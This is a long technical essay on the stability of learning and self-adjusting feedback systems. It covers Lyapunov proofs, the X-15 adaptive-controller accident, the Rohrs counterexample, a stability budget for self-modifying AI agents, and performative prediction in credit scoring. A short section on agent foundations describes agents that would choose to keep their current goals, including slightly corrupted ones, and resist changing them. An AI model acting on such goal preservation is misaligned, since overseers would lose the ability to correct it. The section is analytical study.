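The system is nevertheless stable from every starting point. Take W = ln(1 + x²) + y² and write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

dW/dt = −2s + 2sy − 2y² = −2·[(y − s/2)² + s·(1 − s/4)].

Neither term in the square brackets is negative, and they are both zero only at the origin, so W falls everywhere else. At (3, 2), where the first guess rose, W falls at a rate of 6.2. W also grows without limit far from the origin, so every path converges to the origin. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published this system in 2011, and Chang and colleagues cite such results as a reason to represent V with a neural network.

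A failed search is therefore evidence only about the functions it covered. The method in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) can prove that its chosen family contains no Lyapunov function, but a different family might contain one. Li and colleagues saw a similar gap when they omitted the counterexample stage from their cart-pole training. Every run passed the test on simulated paths, but none passed formal verification. A state where V rises shows that V is the wrong function, but proving instability takes separate evidence, such as a path that never comes back.

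### Learning inside a certified region

Fixed weights are a serious restriction for a system meant to learn from experience. Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause addressed this in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their method starts with a Lyapunov function, a controller that is safe in a small region, and a statistical model that predicts a range for the next state instead of a single value. The method allows an experiment only if the whole predicted range lies inside the certified region.

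Suppose the region is |x| < 10. If the model predicts a next state of 6, give or take 5, the method forbids the action, because the result could be 11. Experiments elsewhere in the region may narrow the prediction to 6, give or take 2, and the method then allows the action. Among the permitted experiments, the method chooses the one whose result is least certain. It then updates the model, improves the controller and recalculates the region, which can grow as the predicted ranges shrink. In simulation, a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum improved in this way without the pendulum falling.

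Spencer Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause followed in 2018 with a neural network that adapts the shape of V to a given controller. Chang and colleagues point out that this method checks relaxed conditions at sampled states, which is weaker than searching the whole region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines learning from data with a complete check by dReal for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height.

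All of this assumes that the plant stays the same while the data come in. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, an experiment changes what the model predicts but not how the pendulum responds. If experiments also changed the pendulum, old measurements would no longer describe it, and the ranges could shrink around the wrong values.

### When the controller changes the plant

A certificate can absorb some change in the plant. Suppose that in one step the model guarantees V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and that model error can add at most e. At the edge of the region, where V = ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)·ρ + e. The system therefore stays inside as long as

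e ≤ κ·ρ.

The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial gives this as a theorem, in a form that its verifier can check.

For the reactor with k = 0.6, the excess temperature halves every minute, so V = |x| gives κ = 0.5. The cooler reaches its maximum of 6 degrees a minute at an excess of 10 degrees, so |x| ≤ 10 is a sensible region. The certificate then covers errors of up to 5 degrees a minute. With unmodelled heating of 5.1 degrees a minute, the excess passes 10 degrees after six minutes, when the cooler is already at its maximum, and the temperature runs away. If the cooler were twice as powerful, the excess would settle at 10.2 degrees under the same heating. Both reactors have the same certificate, so we can't infer anything about their behaviour from it once the error exceeds 5 degrees a minute.

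The proof does not depend on what causes the error. When scale reduces the cooler's effectiveness from 1 to c, the error is 0.6·(1 − c)·x, which stays within 5 degrees throughout the region as long as c is at least one sixth. The certificate therefore still holds if the controller causes the cooler to lose up to five sixths of its effectiveness, but it does not limit how far c will fall.

The recent proofs allow for much smaller disturbances. Wei and colleagues let the disturbance depend on time and on the state, so it can include side effects of the controller's own actions. For the cart-pole, they assume friction of about 0.02 newtons, while the motor can push with 80 newtons. A motor 0.03% weaker than modeled would exceed that allowance at full force. For the drone in a vertical plane, they allow for wind that accelerates it by 0.003 m/s². The real loops may tolerate far more than the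 proofs guarantee.

An engineer can also measure the changed plant, update the model and run the verifier again. This is practical for the cart-pole, where the verifier takes 14 seconds. For the robot arm it takes 9.5 hours, and if the joints wear noticeably in that time, the new certificate will already be out of date. A controller that keeps adjusting its own weights as the plant changes would need a new check after every adjustment, unless someone can prove in advance that the adjustment rule is safe.

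## Controllers that change themselves, from the X-15 to AI agents

Engineers flew aircraft with self-adjusting controllers before anyone could prove that a rule for adjusting them was safe. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes their field, adaptive control, as real-time control of uncertain systems "through adaptation and learning". The field's best-known failure is the loss of an X-15 research aircraft on 15 November 1967.

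### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It flew from dense air to the edge of space and back within minutes. A small movement of the control surfaces turns the aircraft sharply in dense air but does almost nothing in thin air. The controller's gain, which sets how far the surfaces move for a given error, therefore has to change during flight. The pilot selected the gain on two of the three aircraft. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains.

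Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule the MH-96 used to adjust its gain. The controller measured how strongly its own output oscillated at around 0.5 hertz, where signs of instability would appear. It lowered the gain if the oscillation exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This gave pilots a quick and uniform response, and they generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft. But the rule kept the aircraft close to instability, and nobody had proved that the gain would always come down in time.

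The trouble on the last flight began with an experiment. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a second-by-second timeline. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip pod began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported two malfunction lights. He then rocked the wings for a planned observation but exceeded the specified angles, and the aircraft began to drift off heading. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft was 15 degrees off heading at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet and was soon descending at right angles to its path. The control room had no heading display, and a controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". Thirty-six seconds later, Adams reported a spin.

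Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive at 118,000 feet, with a good chance of landing. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

The MH-96 therefore contributed much more to the break-up than to the start of the emergency. Barshi and colleagues trace the start to the arcing equipment, which managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams, and think an early abort would very likely have saved the flight. They attribute the break-up to the loads from the limit cycle. Adams could probably have prevented the break-up by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control,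 as the procedure required. The original accident board also blamed the MH-96 for the break-up, but attributed the heading error to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal one in aerospace to date involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control.

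Dydek and colleagues tested the controller's role in a simulation, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top and spun, and the controller's gains went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It shows that a large loss of control could have caused most of the sequence, but the 80% figure was assumed rather than measured in flight.

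Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, in which a fixed controller provides most of the control and an adaptive part corrects it. A stability proof covers the adaptive part, which keeps its parameters within a fixed bound and ignores errors caused only by a control surface reaching its limit. In simulation, the aircraft completed its manoeuvre after the same failure, which cut the right-hand surface's effective range from 30 degrees to 6. They conclude that a controller like this would have made every X-15 flight safe. That goes well beyond the evidence, because they designed the controller for a loss of control effectiveness and then tested it on that failure, without misleading displays or an overloaded pilot.

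### An adaptive law that was proved stable and then failed

Researchers published stability proofs for adaptive control laws around 1980. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein presented a counterexample in 1982 and published the full version in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

The designer believes that the plant's output y responds to the input u as

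y' = −y + 2u,

and wants it to follow a target response y_m' = −3·y_m + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is u = k_r·r − k_y·y. With k_r = 1.5 and k_y = 1 the match is exact, but the designer doesn't know the plant's coefficients and so cannot calculate these gains. Instead, the controller adjusts them according to the error e = y − y_m:

k_r' = −r·e, k_y' = y·e.

The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = e²/2 + (k_r − 1.5)² + (k_y − 1)², which falls at the rate 3e². The error goes to zero for any bounded command and any starting gains.

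Rohrs and colleagues added a fast component between the controller and the plant, which the designer has left out. The plant now receives v instead of u, where

v'' + 30v' + 229v = 229u.

The component settles in about a third of a second, so leaving it out looks reasonable. With fixed gains, the first-order model is stable for every k_y above −0.5, but the true plant is stable only between −0.5 and about 17. Nothing in the adaptive law keeps k_y below 17, because a high gain is harmless in the model.

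The command is r = 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t). At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the delays in the true plant add up to half a cycle, so the output moves up when the input pushes it down. The law does not account for this reversal, so it responds wrongly to the resulting error. If the gains start at their ideal values, the error on the modelled plant is zero and the gains stay constant. On the true plant, averaging the law over a cycle shows k_r rising by 0.22 per second and k_y by 0.02. The constant part of the command then makes k_y follow k_r upward, since the steady output is right only when k_r = k_y + 0.5. Higher gains also make the oscillation larger, which speeds up the drift. Once k_y passes 17, the loop is unstable.

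This command is unusual because most of it is rapid motion that even the target response would mostly filter out. But Rohrs and colleagues found that a constant command and a small ripple in the measured output are also enough to cause instability. The ripple appears in both y and e, so the product y·e contains its square, which is positive on average. As a result, k_y rises slowly for as long as the ripple lasts. The output can track its target well for most of that time, so tracking performance gives little warning of the instability.

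### The repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to bound the parameters. If the law cannot raise k_y above 10, k_y cannot reach 17. The replacement controller for the X-15 uses a smooth version of this idea, pulling its parameters back when their overall size exceeds a set limit. But the designer has to know the limit beforehand, and here the 17 depends on the component that the designer left out. A tight limit also prevents the controller from adapting to a plant that needs a higher gain, perhaps because of damage. And the gains can still drift within the permitted range.

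A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small, so the controller does not adapt to noise. Its width must exceed the error that noise and the missing dynamics can produce. With Rohrs's first command and the ideal gains, that error reaches 0.41. A dead zone this wide would stop the gains from drifting away from their ideal values, but if the command later became a constant 0.3, the output could stay at zero without triggering any adaptation.

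The remaining repair is persistent excitation, a command that keeps varying enough to determine every gain. A constant command fixes only the relation between k_r and k_y, so the two can rise together without a visible error. Adding a slow oscillation makes a wrong pair of gains produce an error, which the adaptive law then corrects. If the excitation is strong enough, the gains return to near their correct values after small disturbances. But an operator has to keep disturbing the plant, which reduces accuracy and causes wear. The command must also vary at frequencies where the model is accurate. Rohrs's first command varies enough to determine both gains, but it does so at 16.1 radians per second, where the missing component delays the signal by 94 degrees of phase. At 1 radian per second, the delay would be 7.5 degrees.

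### A stability budget for agents

The MH-96 and Rohrs's controller could change only numbers in a fixed rule. Eslami and Yu's five-level framework, from March 2026, extends the analysis to an AI agent that can retune, switch, rewire or re-aim its controller.

| Level | What the agent may change during operation | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An ordinary closed loop |
| 2 | The controller's parameters | A loop whose rule varies over time |
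| 3 | Which of several controllers is in charge | A switched system |
| 4 | How the controller's components are connected | A system with jumps in its structure |
| 5 | The goal, or the design of the controller itself | A system that also contains its own design process |

Suppose that, if the agent changed nothing, a Lyapunov function V would fall at a rate of at least γ·V. Each kind of change uses up part of this decay. Eslami and Yu's condition for stability is

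γ > L_θ·ρ + L_d·η + β·τ + ln(ν_σ)/τ_σ + ln(ν_c)/τ_c.

The first two terms on the right cover adaptation and redesign. ρ and η limit how fast the agent changes its parameters and its design, while L_θ and L_d measure how strongly those changes can increase V. τ is the total latency from sensing, reasoning and tool calls, and β is the penalty per second of latency. The last two terms cover switching between controllers and rewiring. ν is the largest factor by which V can jump at each switch or rewiring, and τ_σ and τ_c are the average times between switches and between rewirings, respectively.

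The logarithm comes from comparing a jump with the decay that follows it. Suppose γ = 1 per second, adaptation lowers the decay rate by 0.4, and each switch can double V. Between switches V falls at a rate of 0.6, so over one interval of length T it changes by a factor of at most 2·e^(−0.6T). This is below 1 only if T exceeds ln 2/0.6, or about 1.16 seconds. If there is no adaptation but each second of latency lowers the decay rate by 0.05, 20 seconds of latency reduce the rate to zero.

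| Adaptation cost | Latency | Decay left for switching | Average time between switches must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1 | 0.69 s |
| 0.4 | 0 s | 0.6 | 1.16 s |
| 0 | 10 s | 0.5 | 1.39 s |
| 0.4 | 4 s | 0.4 | 1.73 s |
| 0 | 20 s | 0 | No interval is long enough |

An agent that always picks whichever controller currently looks best can therefore destabilize a loop that each controller would stabilize alone. To prevent this, Eslami and Yu propose hysteresis, where the agent switches only when its decision score has moved from one threshold, +h, to the opposite one, −h. If the score changes by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. With h = 0.3 and M = 0.5, the minimum gap is 1.2 seconds, which is just long enough for the case in the second row of the table.

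### What the simulation tested

Eslami and Yu tested their conditions on a small linear system with two state variables, two stable modes and a delayed feedback term, but no language model. With γ = 0.609 and a jump factor of 2.2, the theory requires an average of at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The paper's text gives the observed boundary as near 1.2 seconds, which is plausible because a sufficient condition should require somewhat more time than stability needs. The chart's caption gives it as near 1.35 seconds, which would contradict the theorem if the theorem's constants were right.

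There is reason to doubt the constants, because the value 0.609 comes from one mode's matrix without the delayed feedback term. When the delay is zero, that term remains in the printed equation and acts immediately. With the term included, the slowest decay rate in that mode is about 0.10 per second. The close match between theory and simulation therefore only weakly supports the formula.

A further test compared two runs with adaptation, delay and switching active. The margin, γ minus all the penalties, was +0.217 in the run that converged and −4.662 in the run that diverged. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable leading indicator of instability. However, the theorem guarantees only that a loop with a positive margin is stable, and one with a negative margin may be stable too. The two margins are also far apart, and the test included no runs with margins between them. More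 than half the total penalty in the diverging run came from adapting a parameter that, in the equations as printed, has no effect on the plant.

### What the theorems assume

In the latest version of the paper, the agent changes only itself. The plant's dynamics are fixed, and the plant responds to each configuration of the agent by a known rule. If the agent also changes its environment, γ changes too. In the reactor with scale in its pipes, the temperature excess decays at a rate of 0.69 per minute when the cooler is fully effective, 0.22 at half effectiveness, and zero at one sixth. An agent could therefore stay within a budget calculated on the first day and still lose stability.

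The theorem that combines all five costs has a more basic problem, which is that two of its assumptions conflict. Its certificate V covers the plant, the agent's memory, its parameters θ and its design variables d, which include its goals. The theorem assumes that V is at least a fixed multiple of the sum of all their squares, and that V falls at a rate of at least γ·V while θ and d are held fixed. Both assumptions cannot hold when θ or d is not zero. For example, if the plant obeys x' = −x, θ is held at 0.5 and V = x² + θ², then V is still 0.25 at x = 0 and cannot fall further, but the second assumption requires it to. No other choice of V avoids this, because V would approach zero if it kept falling at that rate, while the first assumption keeps it above a positive number as long as θ or d is fixed at a nonzero value.

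Measuring θ from its intended resting value makes that value zero, so the assumption holds there. It still fails at every other value, including those θ passes through on its way to rest.

Eslami and Yu's theorem for adaptation and switching alone avoids this conflict. Its V may also depend on θ, but it lies between two fixed multiples of x², so V is zero whenever x is zero, whatever the value of θ. The theorem proves that the plant settles and that θ stays bounded, but not that θ goes to zero. The 1.16-second example rests on this result, and a separate result covers delay with switching. A combined budget could probably be proved the same way, with a certificate that is zero whenever the plant and memory are at their resting point. The resting point would then have to be the same for every θ and d. Retuning a thermostat can leave its resting point unchanged, but giving it a new target temperature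 moves that point. For an agent that changes its own goals, this approach can offer at most a bound on how far the plant lags behind a moving target, like the one Davydov and Bullo describe.

### Agents that would keep their own goals

Eslami and Yu limit how fast an agent may change its goals. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized reasoning agents, ask whether an agent would choose to change them at all. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that it usually would not, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. In this field, an agent is stable if it would not choose to change its own goals.

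Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to construct such an agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent tiles if it approves successors that follow the same decision rule as itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent runs the reactor and takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule in the same theory. It cannot predict the new version's actions, since it would then have no need for a faster version. It knows only that each action will come with a proof in T. To approve the replacement, it needs the following step:

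If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem of 1955 rules out this step as a general principle, although it looks harmless. For any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The agent can therefore take the step only for actions it has already proved safe. If T allowed the step for every statement, it would allow it for 0 = 1 and, by Löb's theorem, would prove 0 = 1.

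The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve another by this method, so self-improvement would make each version less able to trust its own successor.

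In one reply, Benja Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Agents that use these theories never run out of successors, but each theory is still weaker than the one before, so no agent can approve an exact copy of its own reasoning.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. In the long run it comes to treat its later probabilities as reliable, and it escapes Löb's theorem because it never treats them as certain. However, the procedure doesn't choose actions, and its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long its probabilities take to become accurate.

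Another option is to drop the requirement for general trust. An engineer who checks a Lyapunov function V for a new neural-network controller proves directly that V falls under that controller, without assuming that the controller reasons correctly. This works when the checker can analyse everything the successor might do, as with a network of fixed weights. It doesn't help with the successors that interested Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which are more capable than the agent that has to approve them.

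Control engineers expect a stable system to return to where it was after a small disturbance, but even a perfect tiling agent would not do this. If an accident or a training error changed its goals slightly, it would judge future changes by the new goals and protect those instead. The reactor behaves the same way with k = 0.1, when every temperature is an equilibrium and the excess stays wherever the last disturbance left it.

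## A lender's model that changes its applicants

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will default. Applicants learn that the model lowers the scores of people with many open credit lines, so they close a few before applying. The new applications no longer resemble the training data, so the bank retrains the model, and applicants adjust again. Even without equations for the applicants' behavior like those an engineer has for a pendulum, one can prove that this loop settles, given a suitable loss function and a limit on how strongly applicants respond.

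The proof comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a bank's predictions can do this. A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants can also change their finances to suit the model, which is harder to correct for.

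Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then the graph of that dependence must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. At least one forecast therefore comes true after publication. The argument doesn't show whether a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast will reach one that does.

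### The distribution map

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each feature of an applicant. The distribution map D gives, for every θ, the distribution D(θ) of applicants and outcomes that the bank sees after deploying θ. In the basic theory, D is fixed and has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

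W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε·|θ − φ|.

W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W is the smallest average distance the earth in one pile must travel to form the other. If every applicant responds to model θ by moving a feature from x to x − εθ, then replacing θ with φ moves each applicant's feature by ε·|θ − φ|, so the condition holds. If ε = 0, nobody responds, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

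A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS minimizes, over θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ_PS).

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after its own deployment:

θ_PO minimizes, over θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ).

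In the second definition, θ also appears inside D. An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to lending, shows why this matters. Two groups of applicants are equally large, and the model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for one and 0.5 − θ for the other. The true rates are 0.5 ± (0.2 + 0.2·θ), which depend on θ because treating a group as risky makes it riskier.

| Model | θ | Predicted rates | Actual rates | Mean squared error |
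|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit if nobody responded | 0.20 | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model gets both default rates wrong. It still has the lowest error, because exaggerating the difference between the groups pushes their actual rates further apart and makes individual defaults easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's loss, and the riskier group would be better off under either of the other models.

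A bank can check stability by retraining on its own current data and seeing whether the new model does better. This doesn't work for optimality, because the bank can't tell from data collected under one model how people would respond to another.

### Why weak feedback settles

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data D(θ). Repeated retraining means deploying θ, then G(θ), then G(G(θ)), and so on. The theorem uses two properties of the loss, both concerning its slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the model changes. Strong convexity γ means that the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of change in the model. Smoothness β means that the slope changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. (The original theorem also applies the limit β to changes in the model, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version doesn't need this.) If

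ρ = εβ/γ < 1,

then exactly one stable model exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

For a model with one parameter, the argument has five steps:

1. Deploy two models, θ and φ. By sensitivity, the data they produce are at most ε·|θ − φ| apart.
2. Take any third model and compare its average slope on the two sets of data. By smoothness, the two slopes differ by at most εβ·|θ − φ|.
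3. Let the third model be G(φ). It fits φ's data best, so its slope there is zero. On θ's data, its slope is therefore at most εβ·|θ − φ|.
4. On θ's data the slope is zero at G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(φ) is at least γ·|G(θ) − G(φ)|.
5. Together, γ·|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ εβ·|θ − φ|. Dividing by γ gives |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ ρ·|θ − φ|.

Retraining is therefore a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. The proof makes no assumption about why applicants respond or how well the model can fit them. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how fast the loss itself changes with the data.

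Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ, with ε > 0. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. The outcome is then negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, however small ε is.

### A prediction that raises its own target

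For example, let θ be the average number of missed payments per loan that the bank predicts. The bank charges more when it predicts more missed payments, and higher charges cause more of them, so let the true average be 1 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Here β = γ = 2, so ρ = ε.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
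|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.998 | 2 |
| ε = 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

In the first row, retraining halves the distance to the stable value of 2 every round, just as the reactor's excess heat halved with k = 0.6. The second row also has a fixed point, since 1 + 1.1·(−10) = −10, but retraining moves away from it. The distance grows from 10 to 11 to 12.1, like the temperature of the reactor with its regulator off. A loan can't have −10 or 1,164 missed payments, so the straight-line response would fail at some point. After one round, the two banks have identical models.

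A bank can reduce the loop gain ρ by changing the loss. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty δ·θ² to the squared error, which divides ρ by 1 + δ. With ε = 1.1 and δ = 1.2, ρ falls to 0.5 and retraining settles at a prediction of 0.91 missed payments. The loop is then stable, but borrowers miss 2 payments on average, more than twice the prediction.

### The credit simulation

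Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit data set from Kaggle. They used data on 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each person. Simulated applicants could change three features: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of features, with a penalty that made the loss strongly convex.

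Each applicant wants a low predicted risk but incurs a penalty for changing a feature. The gain is proportional to the change, while the penalty is the square of the change divided by 2ε, so the best choice is to move the feature from x to x − εθ. Changing features never affects whether an applicant defaults. Applicants start every round from their original features, although the published simulator, WhyNot, has an option to carry changes over between rounds.

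The features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying ε by a feature's weight gives how many standard deviations an applicant moves that feature. For a weight of 0.5, that is 0.005 standard deviations when ε = 0.01, 0.5 when ε = 1, and 50 when ε = 100. The runs shown in *Performative Prediction* use these three values of ε and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged when ε was too large.

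Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The penalty gives γ = 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues also tried taking one small step towards the best fit in each round instead of refitting completely. This also converged for small ε, although none of the values met that method's condition. The theorem's condition is tight only in the sense that some loops with ρ = 1 or more fail, as the missed-payments example does, while others still settle. The simulation doesn't measure how strongly real applicants respond, because its designers chose the response.

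### Applicants who respond slowly

Real applicants need time to react. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020), the next population depends on the current one as well as on the model. The paper gives conditions under which retraining converges, and examines groups that respond at different speeds because some have less information or money.

The result of the missed-payments example can change if borrowers respond slowly. If only a fifth of them adjust to the current model each round and the rest go on as before, the loop gain changes from ε to 0.8 + 0.2·ε.

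| ε | Gain if all adjust at once | Gain if a fifth adjust each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5: settles | 0.9: settles slowly |
| 1.1 | 1.1: runs away | 1.02: runs away slowly |
| −1.5 | −1.5: swings ever more widely | 0.5: settles |

A negative ε describes a self-defeating prediction, as when some US school districts give extra help to pupils whom a model expects not to graduate. Slow responses reduce the swings in such a loop, but in a runaway loop they only slow the growth, which makes it harder to notice. With ε = 1.1, slow responses bring the prediction to 2.2 after ten rounds instead of 15.9. Retraining less often isn't always safer. If the bank in the last row keeps each model for eight rounds, most borrowers have adjusted by the time it retrains, so the gain is −1.08 and the swings grow.

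The response may also depend on every model deployed so far, as when listeners' tastes reflect years of recommendations from a music service. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows any such dependence but gives a different guarantee, that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the whole sequence of models produced, though a different sequence might have produced better data.

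The applicants' response may also drift. Hardt shows that if the gain always stays below some fixed number less than 1, the effect of the loop's starting point still fades. The loop then follows a moving target, like the systems Davydov and Bullo describe, and settles only if the drift settles.

### Updates from samples

So far the bank has known the exact average in every round. In practice it sees a limited number of loans, and each round's sampling error affects the next round's data. In the missed-payments example, the error after retraining is ε times the old error plus a new sampling error. With ε = 0.9, the error builds up until its typical size is 2.3 times that of one round's sampling error. If the bank ignored the error carried over from earlier rounds, its 95% confidence intervals would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time.

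In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out how these errors accumulate in general. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended the work under the same title. They found in experiments that intervals that ignore inherited error can fall well short of their stated coverage, even after many rounds of retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below one half, retraining from samples reaches a small neighborhood of the stable model and stays there. The number of samples their proof uses grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and an outcome, halving the size of the neighborhood takes about 2,000 times as much data per round in the proof. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies samples from a population with memory and describes a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

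### Measuring the response

Two rounds of retraining can be enough to measure the loop gain, which Hardt does by dividing the second change in the model by the first. In the missed-payments example with ε = 0.5, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5, and the bank can calculate the stable value of 2 before the model reaches it. With ε = 1.1, the ratio is 1.1, so the bank learns of the danger after two rounds.

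The method assumes that nothing else changes between the two rounds. If missed payments also rise by 0.1 for unrelated reasons, the bank measures 0.6 instead of 0.5. Sampling error would also keep most banks from telling a gain of 1.02 from one of 0.98.

Another method is to deploy slightly different models at the same time, such as different prices in different local markets, and compare the data. Li, Li and colleagues' procedure needs one extra deployment for each parameter. The trials also have to be long enough, because a short one can make an unsafe loop look safe. In the slow loop with ε = 1.1, raising the prediction by 1 for a single round raises missed payments by only 0.22. Both methods measure the response only near the models the bank has tried, but ε has to cover every pair of models.

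There is little field evidence. Hardt writes that in real settings a model's influence is "a first-order term", citing a 2024 experiment in which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues randomly rearranged online search results and measured the effect on clicks. The experiment shows that rankings steer people, but it doesn't give a value of ε for a retraining loop. The lending simulation above used real records for its starting population but assumed how that population responds. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* notes that most work in the field is theoretical and relies on strict assumptions, which makes it hard to apply.

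### The same terms for a language agent

A language agent also produces data that later change it, so we can try to match the theory's terms one by one.

| Term | For the lender | For a language agent | Measured counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ | Weights on an applicant's features | Model weights, plus the instructions and notes the agent reads | Partly: versions can be saved, but there is no agreed distance between them |
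| Deployment | A round of lending | Releasing a version, or starting a task with revised notes | Yes, in logs |
| Induced data D(θ) | Applications and repayments | Tool results, files, users' replies and ratings | Partly: logs cover only versions that ran |
| Loss ℓ | Prediction error | Task score, reward or rating | Partly: many tasks have no agreed score |
| Retraining G | Best fit to new data | Further training, or rewriting the notes | Missing for notes: rewriting them need not minimize any stated loss |
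| Sensitivity ε | Estimated from trials | Change in data per unit of change in the agent | Missing |
| β and γ | Calculated from the loss | The same properties of the agent's loss | Missing: large neural networks are not strongly convex in their weights |

The missing distance is the most basic problem, because calculating ε requires dividing by it. Adding the word "not" to an instruction file is a tiny edit that can reverse what the agent does. Hardt's analysis suggests a solution, since it measures the distance between two models by their predictions instead of their parameters. Developers could similarly compare what two versions of an agent do on a fixed set of tasks. They would still need to measure how much each difference in behavior changes the data that come back. Trying one variation per parameter is feasible for a credit model with eleven parameters but not for a language model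 with billions.

The theory fits more closely when only a small part of the system learns. Gao and colleagues apply it to a router, a component that chooses which language model answers each request. The deployed router determines which answers the system collects, and the router is next trained on those answers. Here θ contains only the router's parameters, and the router's designers can choose a strongly convex loss.

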